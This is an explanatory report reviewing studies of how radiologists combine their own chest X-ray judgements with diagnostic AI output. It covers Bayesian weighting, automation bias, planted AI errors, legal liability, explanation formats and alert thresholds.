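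The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (the X-ray sign of airspace disease) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormal appearance of the heart or the structures around it).

The researchers have made the data public. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, Collab-CXR, which covers 104 findings. It also includes the five experts' individual answers, a survey of the participants, and a log of their clicks and slider movements, so other researchers can test different explanations on the same readings.

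### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of each radiologist's estimate and the AI's would give an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. This is better than the AI alone, so the radiologists must have had useful information that the AI lacked.

When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the gap between those estimates and their own shrank by 18.3%. In the closing survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. But their average error, about 23 points without AI or clinical history, did not improve with AI, and they took 4% longer per patient. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the error by 4.0%, or about 0.9 points.

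The benefit of the history depends partly on the reference standard, because the five experts had seen the history too. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average opinion of the other participants when they saw only the X-ray, the benefit of the history disappeared and the AI appeared to raise the error by 1.9 points. That standard has the opposite bias, since it treats the unassisted majority as correct and penalises anyone whom extra information moves away from it. When the researchers kept the five experts but used their average probability rather than a yes-or-no verdict, the AI lowered the error by 0.6 points. The average effect of the AI was therefore small, and whether it raised or lowered the error depends on the reference standard.

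Radiologists also did slightly better with AI on a simpler measure. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Across all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it.

The small average effect combines gains on some X-rays with losses on others. When the AI's estimate of the chance of a finding was below 20%, radiologists who saw it made smaller errors. When the estimate was in the middle of the scale, they made larger errors and more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few X-rays had an AI estimate above 80% to say much about that range.

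Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the radiologist's estimate without AI. AI support helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted the cases by the same unassisted estimates they then compared with the assisted ones. Sorting by the AI's estimate avoids this problem, because that estimate is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it. The harm from middling AI estimates is therefore the more reliable result.

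### How much weight should the AI get?

This harm is puzzling because a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate has more information than one who doesn't. Someone who used all the information correctly might gain nothing from a vague estimate, but would not do worse on average. To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those an ideal reasoner would make using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability based on new evidence.

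The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among patients with the disease as among those without it. If an AI score occurs in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, its likelihood ratio is 4. That score would raise odds of 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

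People may give the evidence more or less weight than the rule does. The researchers therefore used a formula from the economist David Grether that adds two weights:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The weight on the AI's evidence is *b*, and the weight on the radiologist's own judgement is *d*. For an ideal reasoner, both equal 1. A radiologist shows automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger. Written without logarithms, the formula raises each quantity to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If *b* is 0.5, a score that should quadruple the odds only doubles them, because raising 4 to the power of 0.5 gives 2.

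Automation neglect wastes information, but if *d* is 1 and the radiologist has the right likelihood ratio, it can't make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose a radiologist's own odds are 0.25 and they recommend follow-up when the odds are above 0.30. If the AI's score should multiply the odds by 1.3, the correct odds are 0.325, and the patient should get follow-up. With *b* = 0.5, the radiologist reaches only 0.285 and does not recommend it, which is the same decision they would have made without the AI. If stronger evidence moved the radiologist past the threshold, the correct odds would be past it too, so the change would be right.

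Automation neglect alone therefore cannot explain why middling AI estimates made radiologists worse. Automation bias could, because a radiologist who gives the AI too much weight may adjust their own estimate too far. But a radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio and adjust in the wrong direction.

### Two readings of the same image

The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so their estimates rely partly on the same information. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI's adds less than a separate test would. The correct likelihood ratio for the AI's estimate is therefore the one for patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist, which can be very different from the ratio for all patients. Agarwal and colleagues call the failure to account for this overlap "signal dependence neglect".

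The difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. The radiologist notices a faint shadow on 400 of the X-rays, and the AI gives some of the 1,000 X-rays a middling score.

| Radiologist and AI | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, middling AI score | 28 | 160 |
| Shadow, other AI score | 52 | 160 |
| No shadow, middling AI score | 2 | 20 |
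| No shadow, other AI score | 18 | 560 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Of the 400 patients whose X-rays have a shadow, 80 have pneumonia and 320 do not, so the radiologist's own odds of pneumonia for a patient with a shadow are 80/320, or 0.25. The radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds are above 0.30, so without the AI this patient would not get it.

The AI then gives the X-ray a middling score. Among all 1,000 patients, 30 of the 100 with pneumonia (30%) and 180 of the 900 without pneumonia (20%) have such a score, so the score alone multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 1.5. But the radiologist already knows that this patient has a shadow. Among patients with a shadow, 28 of the 80 with pneumonia (35%) and 160 of the 320 without pneumonia (50%) have a middling score, so for this patient the score multiplies the odds by 0.7. The correct odds are 0.175, which matches the first row of the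 table, where 28 patients have pneumonia and 160 do not.

The same AI score can raise or lower the estimated chance of pneumonia, depending on the group of patients. Most patients without pneumonia have clear lungs and low scores, so among all patients a middling score is a reason to suspect pneumonia. Among patients whose X-rays show a shadow, the AI usually gives real pneumonia a high score, so a middling score is mildly reassuring.

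A radiologist with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 who ignores the overlap uses 1.5 instead of 0.7 and reaches odds of 0.25 × √1.5, or 0.306. That is just above the threshold, so the radiologist wrongly recommends follow-up, a mistake they would not have made without the AI.

Giving the AI more weight would make this error worse. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would reach 0.375 with *b* = 1, but only 0.278 with *b* = 0.26, and would then keep the correct decision. In cases like this, automation neglect reduces the effect of ignoring the overlap, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could lead to worse decisions. They would also need to learn what a given score means when they have already seen something on the X-ray, which is hard without finding out later which patients were ill.

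### The weights the radiologists used

To estimate *b* and *d*, Agarwal and colleagues used readings from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. They took each radiologist's own odds from the slider position set without AI. They then trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict the experts' verdict from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unassisted ones. This gave them the likelihood ratio an ideal reasoner would use, which they compared with the ratio for the AI's estimate alone.

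The table compares three descriptions of how the radiologists might have reasoned. The last column shows how badly each one fitted the data, so a lower number is better.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's evidence | *b* | *d* | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the overlap | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Allows for the overlap | 0.23 | 0.99 | 29.4 |
| Allows for the overlap and uses estimates for other findings too | 0.49 | 1.02 | 28.4 |

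The description in which radiologists ignore the overlap fitted far better than the other two, and statistical tests rejected both alternatives. Its estimate of 0.26 for *b* means that AI evidence that should have quadrupled the odds multiplied them by only about 1.4. The result also suggests that radiologists did not use the AI's estimate for one finding to adjust their opinion of another.

The clearest evidence that radiologists ignored the overlap comes from cases where the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%. In these cases, radiologists who saw the estimate gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not. An ideal reasoner would have lowered their probability after seeing it. Automation neglect can't explain the increase, because it would only make the reduction too small.

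The increase makes sense if radiologists compared the AI's estimate with how common the findings usually are. The experts judged the two main findings present in about 15% of cases. An AI estimate of 30% is twice that, so it seems like a reason to be more suspicious. But a radiologist who has already looked at the X-ray no longer starts from 15%.

Agarwal and colleagues also divided the readings according to what the overlap should do.

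| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not overstated | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Points the wrong way | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

The groups' gains and losses, weighted by each group's share, cancel almost exactly, which would explain why the AI had so little effect on average. However, the groups depend partly on the radiologists' unassisted estimates, so regression to the mean may have exaggerated the differences between them. The estimates of *b* and *d* are less exposed to this problem because the researchers used other radiologists' opinions on the same X-ray to reduce the effect of one radiologist's inconsistency.

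### Neglect of the AI, or general caution?

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for ignoring the overlap. The main analysis takes the radiologists' slider positions at face value, but they may use the slider badly. Suppose a radiologist says 40% for cases in which the finding is present only 20% of the time. The ideal reasoner would correct that exaggeration as well as add the AI's evidence, so the radiologist's poor use of the slider would look like a mistake in using the AI.

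Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after recalibrating each radiologist's unassisted estimates, so that an estimate of 20% meant the condition was present in about 20% of such cases. All three descriptions fitted less well, but the one in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. Its weights changed considerably, with *b* rising from 0.26 to 0.59 and *d* falling from 0.87 to 0.62.

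The two weights are nearly equal, so there is little sign that radiologists favoured their own judgement over the AI's. A newer version of the paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, August 2026), points out that equal weights below 1 pull the final estimate towards even odds without favouring either source. A radiologist with such weights is too cautious about all the evidence, including their own. The newer version uses a different prediction method, gradient-boosted trees, and still concludes that radiologists make both mistakes.

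The results for other findings lean towards automation neglect. Across all findings for which the AI gave a probability, *b* was 0.18 and *d* was 1.05, and the description that ignores the overlap again fitted best. For the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the data could not clearly distinguish the three descriptions.

If radiologists need to know how reliable their own judgment is to weigh the AI's opinion, those who know this better should gain more from the AI. Martin tested this by comparing each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy on the X-rays they read without AI. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy improved more with AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with about half a percentage point of extra improvement. But the result narrowly lost statistical significance when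 each radiologist counted equally, and it was not significant with two other measures of how well confidence matched accuracy.

### Would the same happen with other software and other readers?

The AI's advantage over the radiologists depends on the finding and on who sets the standard. When the five experts set it, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. When the standard was the average opinion of the other participants, the AI did better than only 43% or 48%, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. The AI did better than 89% of the radiologists on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but better than only 43% on pneumothorax. Where the AI is no better than the typical radiologist, it is less of a mistake for radiologists to move their estimates only a little towards the AI's.

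A standard that does not rely on anyone's opinion of the image would help to settle this. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a way to measure what an AI adds to radiologists' written reports, using two blood tests, NT-proBNP and troponin, as the standard. Both test for heart problems, so the method would cover only a small part of what a chest X-ray can show.

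CheXpert is also an old model, dating from 2019, and it shrinks each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels before analysing it. A more accurate model would probably give fewer intermediate estimates, which were the harmful ones. But it would still analyse the same image as the radiologist, so the overlap would remain.

Most commercial products mark a location, whereas the radiologists in this experiment saw only a probability. This difference may matter more than the age of the model. If the AI gives a 40% chance of airspace opacity, the radiologist can only decide how much to believe it. If it draws a box, the radiologist can look again at that spot and may notice something new. The box then changes the radiologist's own evidence, which the formula with *b* and *d* treats as fixed. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) treat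 the presentation of the AI's output as something to optimise, because people respond differently to different presentations. On that view, 0.26 describes how radiologists responded to this display and should not be assumed to hold for others.

The remote setting seems to be a smaller problem. Only 14% of the participants were based in the United States by the paper's count, or 17% according to Moehring and colleagues, and none of the participants' answers affected a patient. Yet they were as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays. Both groups disagreed with the experts on 19.4% of judgements about the two main findings. Offering some participants, chosen at random, the chance to win a $120 gift card for accurate answers made no significant difference to their accuracy. However, radiologists ordinarily write a report and seldom have to give a numerical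 probability for each finding.

The participants had little time to learn how the AI behaved. They read instructions, watched a video, saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a short quiz. About 60% had used some AI tool before, but none had worked with this one for months and seen whether its estimates were correct.

Experience with an AI can change how often radiologists accept its findings. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Goldsmith-Pinkham followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI on scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. Their *b* in the formula may have risen. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have become used to agreeing with it. Greater agreement alone doesn't show that they had learned to allow for the overlap. Radiologists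 who give the AI more weight without allowing for the overlap can make more errors like those in the pneumonia example.

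## What happens when the AI is wrong?

Wrong AI results can make radiologists miss cancers they would have found alone and order scans they would not otherwise have ordered. A radiologist may accept a false alarm and report disease on a healthy X-ray, or accept a false all-clear and call a diseased X-ray normal. A false alarm points to something the radiologist can check, but a false all-clear does not, so the radiologist will find the disease only by searching the image as carefully as if there were no software.

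### Measuring the harm

Counting how often readers repeat the AI's mistakes exaggerates the harm, because readers would have made many of those mistakes anyway. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a study of pathology (the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and readers gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12, they changed from a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one.

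To measure the harm from AI errors, researchers need to compare how readers judge the same images with and without AI. The harm is the rise in the miss rate on diseased images that the software called normal, and in the false-positive rate on healthy images that it flagged. Good software makes too few mistakes for a small study to measure either rise, so most researchers deliberately include wrong results among the correct ones.

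### Ninety X-rays read four times

An experiment at Rhode Island Hospital measured both kinds of harm on chest X-rays. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 images four times, in sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had biopsy-proven lung cancer, and the other half had a CT that showed no nodule or mass.

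In the first session, the radiologists had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. The radiologists thought they were testing several AI programs, but the researchers had chosen every answer themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling 4 cancers normal and 8 healthy X-rays abnormal.

The researchers also varied what they told the radiologists about the AI results. In two sessions, they said the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another, they said the results would be deleted. In one of the two "kept" sessions, a box also outlined the suspicious area on every X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal. The table shows the errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

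| Condition | Cancers missed after a false all-clear | Healthy patients sent for CT after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers without AI, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. False alarms also did harm, though the radiologists were already sending half of these healthy patients for a CT without AI. They had no clinical history and believed all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. On the X-rays where the AI was right, they did better with it than without it.

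Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give AI too little weight on average, but a radiologist who underuses many correct results can still follow a wrong one.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of mammography, the X-ray examination of the breast. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, so some of them may never have examined the cancer properly.

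The effects of the file and the box at Rhode Island are much less certain than the effect of wrong results. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left five. Five people reading eight X-rays make 40 readings, so the difference between 86.0% and 80.5% is about two readings. That difference was statistically significant, but the matching difference for false all-clears, about one reading in 20, was not.

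Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (20.7% against 33.0%), and this difference was also significant. Yet the software drew no box on X-rays it called normal, so a box can't have shown radiologists where these cancers were. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on flagged X-rays and left more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 images for the fourth time, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

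### The legal risk of disagreeing

The file could matter as evidence in a lawsuit. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which 652 people acting as jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 considered one who had missed a cancer. Some learned that an AI had found the abnormality, and others learned that the AI had missed it too.

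Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When both had missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That fell to a third among jurors who also learned that only 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong, presumably because a bleed missed by such reliable software seemed harder to find. Jurors who knew that half of the AI's flags were false were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had overruled a correct one. Bernstein, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview with AJMC (2026) that without such figures, people believe AI to be more accurate than it is.

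The jurors read a short description of a case, which is very different from sitting through a trial. Still, doctors have reason to worry. In the news article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The jurors judged only cases of missed disease, so this risk gives radiologists a motive to go along with a doubtful flag. It gives them little reason to challenge an all-clear, because if they miss disease, the record will show that the software missed it too.

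### Good software and poor software

The Rhode Island radiologists had been told that each program had an AUC above 0.85. *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether readers respond differently to good and poor software without being told which they have. Twenty chest radiologists and ten residents first read 120 X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The researchers then split the readers into two equally skilled groups. In the second session, one group used a network trained on a full set of examples, and the other used a version trained on a tenth of them.

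RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) compares two versions of an AI, one more accurate than the other. They were almost equally good on easy images, but on images of intermediate difficulty the better one was right 85% of the time and the poorer one 45%. With the better AI, readers' AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.82, the share of cancers they found rose from 53% to 63%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Readers given the poorer AI had an AUC of 0.75 both with and without it. Because this second group did not improve, it is less likely that the first group gained merely from looking at the images again.

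Readers changed their first answer to follow the better AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%), and to follow the poorer one in 229 of 386 (59%). They were a little more sceptical of the poorer AI, but on balance it did not help them.

One of those changes concerned a 65-year-old man who had come for a health check. A chest radiologist with 17 years of experience marked a mass in his upper right lung as cancer. In the second session, the poorer AI showed the image as normal, and the radiologist withdrew the finding. A CT scan showed a 3 cm mass, which was an invasive cancer. The opposite happened with the better AI. A radiologist with 16 years of experience had read an X-ray as normal but, after seeing the AI's flag, marked a cancer that measured 6.8 cm across.

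Commercial software can mislead doctors in the same way. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* includes a case in which a physician withdrew a correct finding after a commercial product missed the cancer.

Lee and colleagues found no link between readers' accuracy with AI support and their characteristics, including their experience with AI and attitudes to it. In other fields of radiology, professional experience partly protected readers from the effects of wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and simulated AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

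*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a larger difference between experience levels when the AI gave false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI and only 7 of 30 with it, whereas very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. But the groups were small, and the accuracy of even the most experienced mammography readers fell by more than 33 percentage points.

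### Do explanations improve judgement?

Many developers hope that radiologists will catch more of the AI's mistakes if the software shows the reasons for its output. An explanation that improves judgement should make people more likely to accept correct advice and less likely to accept wrong advice. An explanation that makes them more likely to accept both has only increased their reliance on the software.

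An experiment led by Johns Hopkins University compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians. Of these, 132 were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician viewed eight chest X-rays. After each one, they received advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId and could accept, edit or reject that advice. Expert radiologists had prepared the advice, and for each physician it was right in six cases and wrong in two.

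Half of the study used local explanations, which drew a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other half used global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

| | Marked region | Comparison with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
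| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The marked region clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three in four physicians gave a wrong diagnosis with either explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no readings without advice, so it can't show how many of these physicians would have been right on their own.

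Wrong advice can report a disease that is absent or miss one that is present, and two of the cases show these errors separately. In the first, the X-ray was normal, but when the advice was pneumonia, only 17 of 56 physicians called it normal. In the second, the X-ray showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. When the advice was that this X-ray was normal, only 10 of 48 physicians diagnosed the hernia, compared with 149 of 170 when the advice was correct.

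The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is high when physicians quickly end up agreeing with the advice. Simple trust was higher when the advice came with a marked region, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong advice. Physicians did not rate advice with a marked region as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the marking was influencing them. Yi, one of the researchers, told RSNA that radiologists need to be aware of this pitfall when they use AI.

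Marking the region therefore seems to have increased reliance on the AI's advice more than it improved judgement. That can still be worthwhile if the advice is usually right. When the advice is right in three cases out of four, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with the marked region and 70.5% for the comparison. If the figures held at other error rates, the comparison would be more accurate only if the advice were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. This calculation again gives both kinds of error equal weight.

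*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) cannot separate judgement from reliance, because all the advice in the experiment was correct. The researchers gave 223 physicians written findings and a diagnosis for each X-ray, with or without arrows pointing to the relevant area. They told half of the physicians that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. They counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%.

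On that measure, arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine doctors and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant. Physicians also agreed more often with advice labelled as AI. Radiologists were more confident in their diagnosis when they thought an AI had given the advice, but neither group rated the quality of AI-labelled advice higher.

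An earlier experiment by the same group did include wrong advice, and physicians often failed to dismiss it. They gave correct AI advice an average quality rating of 4.96 out of 7, compared with 5.28 in the later experiment, where the AI was always right. Advice labelled as human got nearly the same rating in both. The mistakes may have lowered physicians' opinion of the AI more than their opinion of the human colleague, but this is weak evidence because the experiments used different physicians and took place two years apart.

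Written explanations are a newer risk, because a language model can produce a fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis. Song and colleagues had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with help from two older OpenAI models, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Readers were more likely to accept a suggestion when it was better argued, whether it was right or wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a woman's chest wall mass was a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted it. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

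Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect. When the advice was wrong, a correct explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI. For example, a model might correctly describe a shadow at the base of the lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. A reader who checks the description finds it accurate and may trust the diagnosis too.

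The format of the explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) reports that doctors performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may help because readers can check each step and find the one that is wrong. This is the best evidence in this report that an explanation can improve judgement, but it doesn't extend to the boxes and heat maps of most chest X-ray products, which mark a location without giving reasons.

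### Are the planted errors realistic?

In many of these experiments, the AI is wrong much more often than a hospital would accept. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was right on the first 10 images, to win the readers' trust, then wrong on 12 of the next 40. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set in the eye-tracking study had 14 false all-clears and 14 false alarms among 60 mammograms. The totals from such experiments therefore cannot be applied to daily practice.

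The Rhode Island experiment was more realistic than it looks, although it did exaggerate the number of cancers. Its imaginary AI raised 8 false alarms on 90 X-rays, or 0.09 per X-ray. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three real products on people who had come for health screening and found between 0.065 and 0.147 false alarms per X-ray. The imaginary AI also missed 4 of 45 cancers, a smaller share than any of the seven commercial products missed in the comparison mentioned earlier.

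How far a radiologist can trust the software's result depends on whether it flagged the X-ray. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 5 have a visible cancer. The software flags 4 of the people with cancer and 80 healthy people, so only 4 of its 84 flags are correct. Of the 916 people it doesn't flag, 1 has a visible cancer.

| | Rhode Island experiment | Invented screening example |
|---|---|---|
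| Flags that are right | 41 of 49 (84%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |
| All-clears that are wrong | 4 of 41 (10%) | 1 of 916 (0.1%) |

Radiologists in the screening example would soon learn that most flags are false, so they would probably accept far fewer of them than the 80% or more accepted at Rhode Island. The Seoul screening trial supports this, since radiologists there made as many false referrals with AI as without it. Users of real software also say they are much more sceptical. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that looks for bleeding in the brain, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. They may act differently when they are tired and the queue is long.

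The harm from false all-clears is harder to estimate. They would be very rare in screening, so they might do little harm in total. But after hundreds of correct all-clears in a row, a radiologist has good reason to check less carefully, and might be more easily misled by a wrong one than the readers in any of these experiments were. A short experiment with many planted errors can't test this.

Planted errors can also differ in kind from the errors real software makes. The Rhode Island researchers chose wrong AI results for X-rays that radiologists were likely to read correctly. They argue that this made their readers harder to mislead, so the effect may be larger in practice. But it also meant that wrong results could change more correct readings than they would in practice, because real software tends to miss the same nodules that radiologists do.

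The pathology study can help show whether people also follow mistakes that were not planted, because its AI made its mistakes by itself. Readers changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 readings, mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. With AI support, 477 readings changed from wrong to right. In 27 of the AI's 120 mistakes, the readers gave a different diagnosis from the AI's. Even if all 27 had been right to begin with, the AI would have misled 12 of the 39 readers who started with the correct answer, or 31%. Some of the 12 may have been inconsistent between readings, but the figure suggests that people also follow natural mistakes.

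### Tests of remedies

Showing how confident the AI is can only help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the displayed confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so it could not help physicians spot bad advice. In a breast cancer task in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer, and their performance fell slightly. The researchers attribute the decline to over-reliance on the AI, but the low confidence may also have made people less willing to follow correct advice.

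A more informative warning did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived the case ratings from those of three other language models. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

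The trial does not show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light was responsible. The traffic light is more likely, because a general figure can't identify which recommendations are wrong. The traffic light would be harder to reproduce for chest X-rays if several programs tend to miss the same faint nodules, since they would then agree on a false all-clear. Developers are working on similar warnings for imaging. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes software that indicates how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is, with a reported sensitivity of 93%. Sensitivity alone does not show whether radiologists would resist the AI's mistakes.

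There is less direct evidence for training. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz argues in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that understanding how the software works helps radiologists judge when it might be misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* enrolled only doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, then compared the effects of flawed and error-free recommendations. This design tests whether trained doctors can still be misled, but it can't measure the course's effect without an untrained group. The physicians in the traffic-light trial had also received AI training, and the warnings still improved their scores, so training had not made warnings unnecessary.

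Hospitals could also delete the AI's results after each reading, as the Rhode Island researchers pretended to do. Radiologists might then feel freer to disagree with the AI, but the hospital would lose the record of disagreements it needs to find where the software goes wrong. Giving courts the software's error rates would ease the same legal pressure while keeping that record.

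## How does the alert threshold change what radiologists report?

Lowering the alert threshold can greatly increase the number of X-rays the software flags. At one hospital, a lower threshold would have raised the share of outpatients flagged for pleural effusion from 11% to 44%. The effect on radiologists' reports seems to be much smaller, though the evidence comes mainly from one reader study in Osaka.

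### Who sets the threshold, and by what rule?

The manufacturer usually sets the threshold, and hospitals may not be able to see the scores below it. An emergency department in Mardin, Turkey, routinely uses a product that scores each finding from 1 to 100 and flags scores above 50. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared this product with an emergency physician. They had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they couldn't work out how it would have performed at any other threshold.

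Fixed thresholds also make it hard to tell which of two products is better. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products at their default thresholds on 1,707 X-rays. One was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and effusions, and the other was more specific for all three. Two equally good products would show this same difference if one manufacturer had chosen lower thresholds.

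A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index does not account for how rare the disease is. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, it is 0.70 for both thresholds, yet the lower one adds 19 false alarms for each extra nodule found. In an enriched test set of 500 X-rays with nodules and 500 without, the same change in threshold would add only one false alarm per extra nodule.

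Developers can instead decide how sensitive the software must be and accept the resulting specificity. For tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization (WHO) asks for at least 90% sensitivity and at least 70% specificity. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) tested three versions of a tuberculosis product in rural South Africa and found no threshold that met both targets. They then looked for thresholds that came close to a senior radiologist's sensitivity of 81%.

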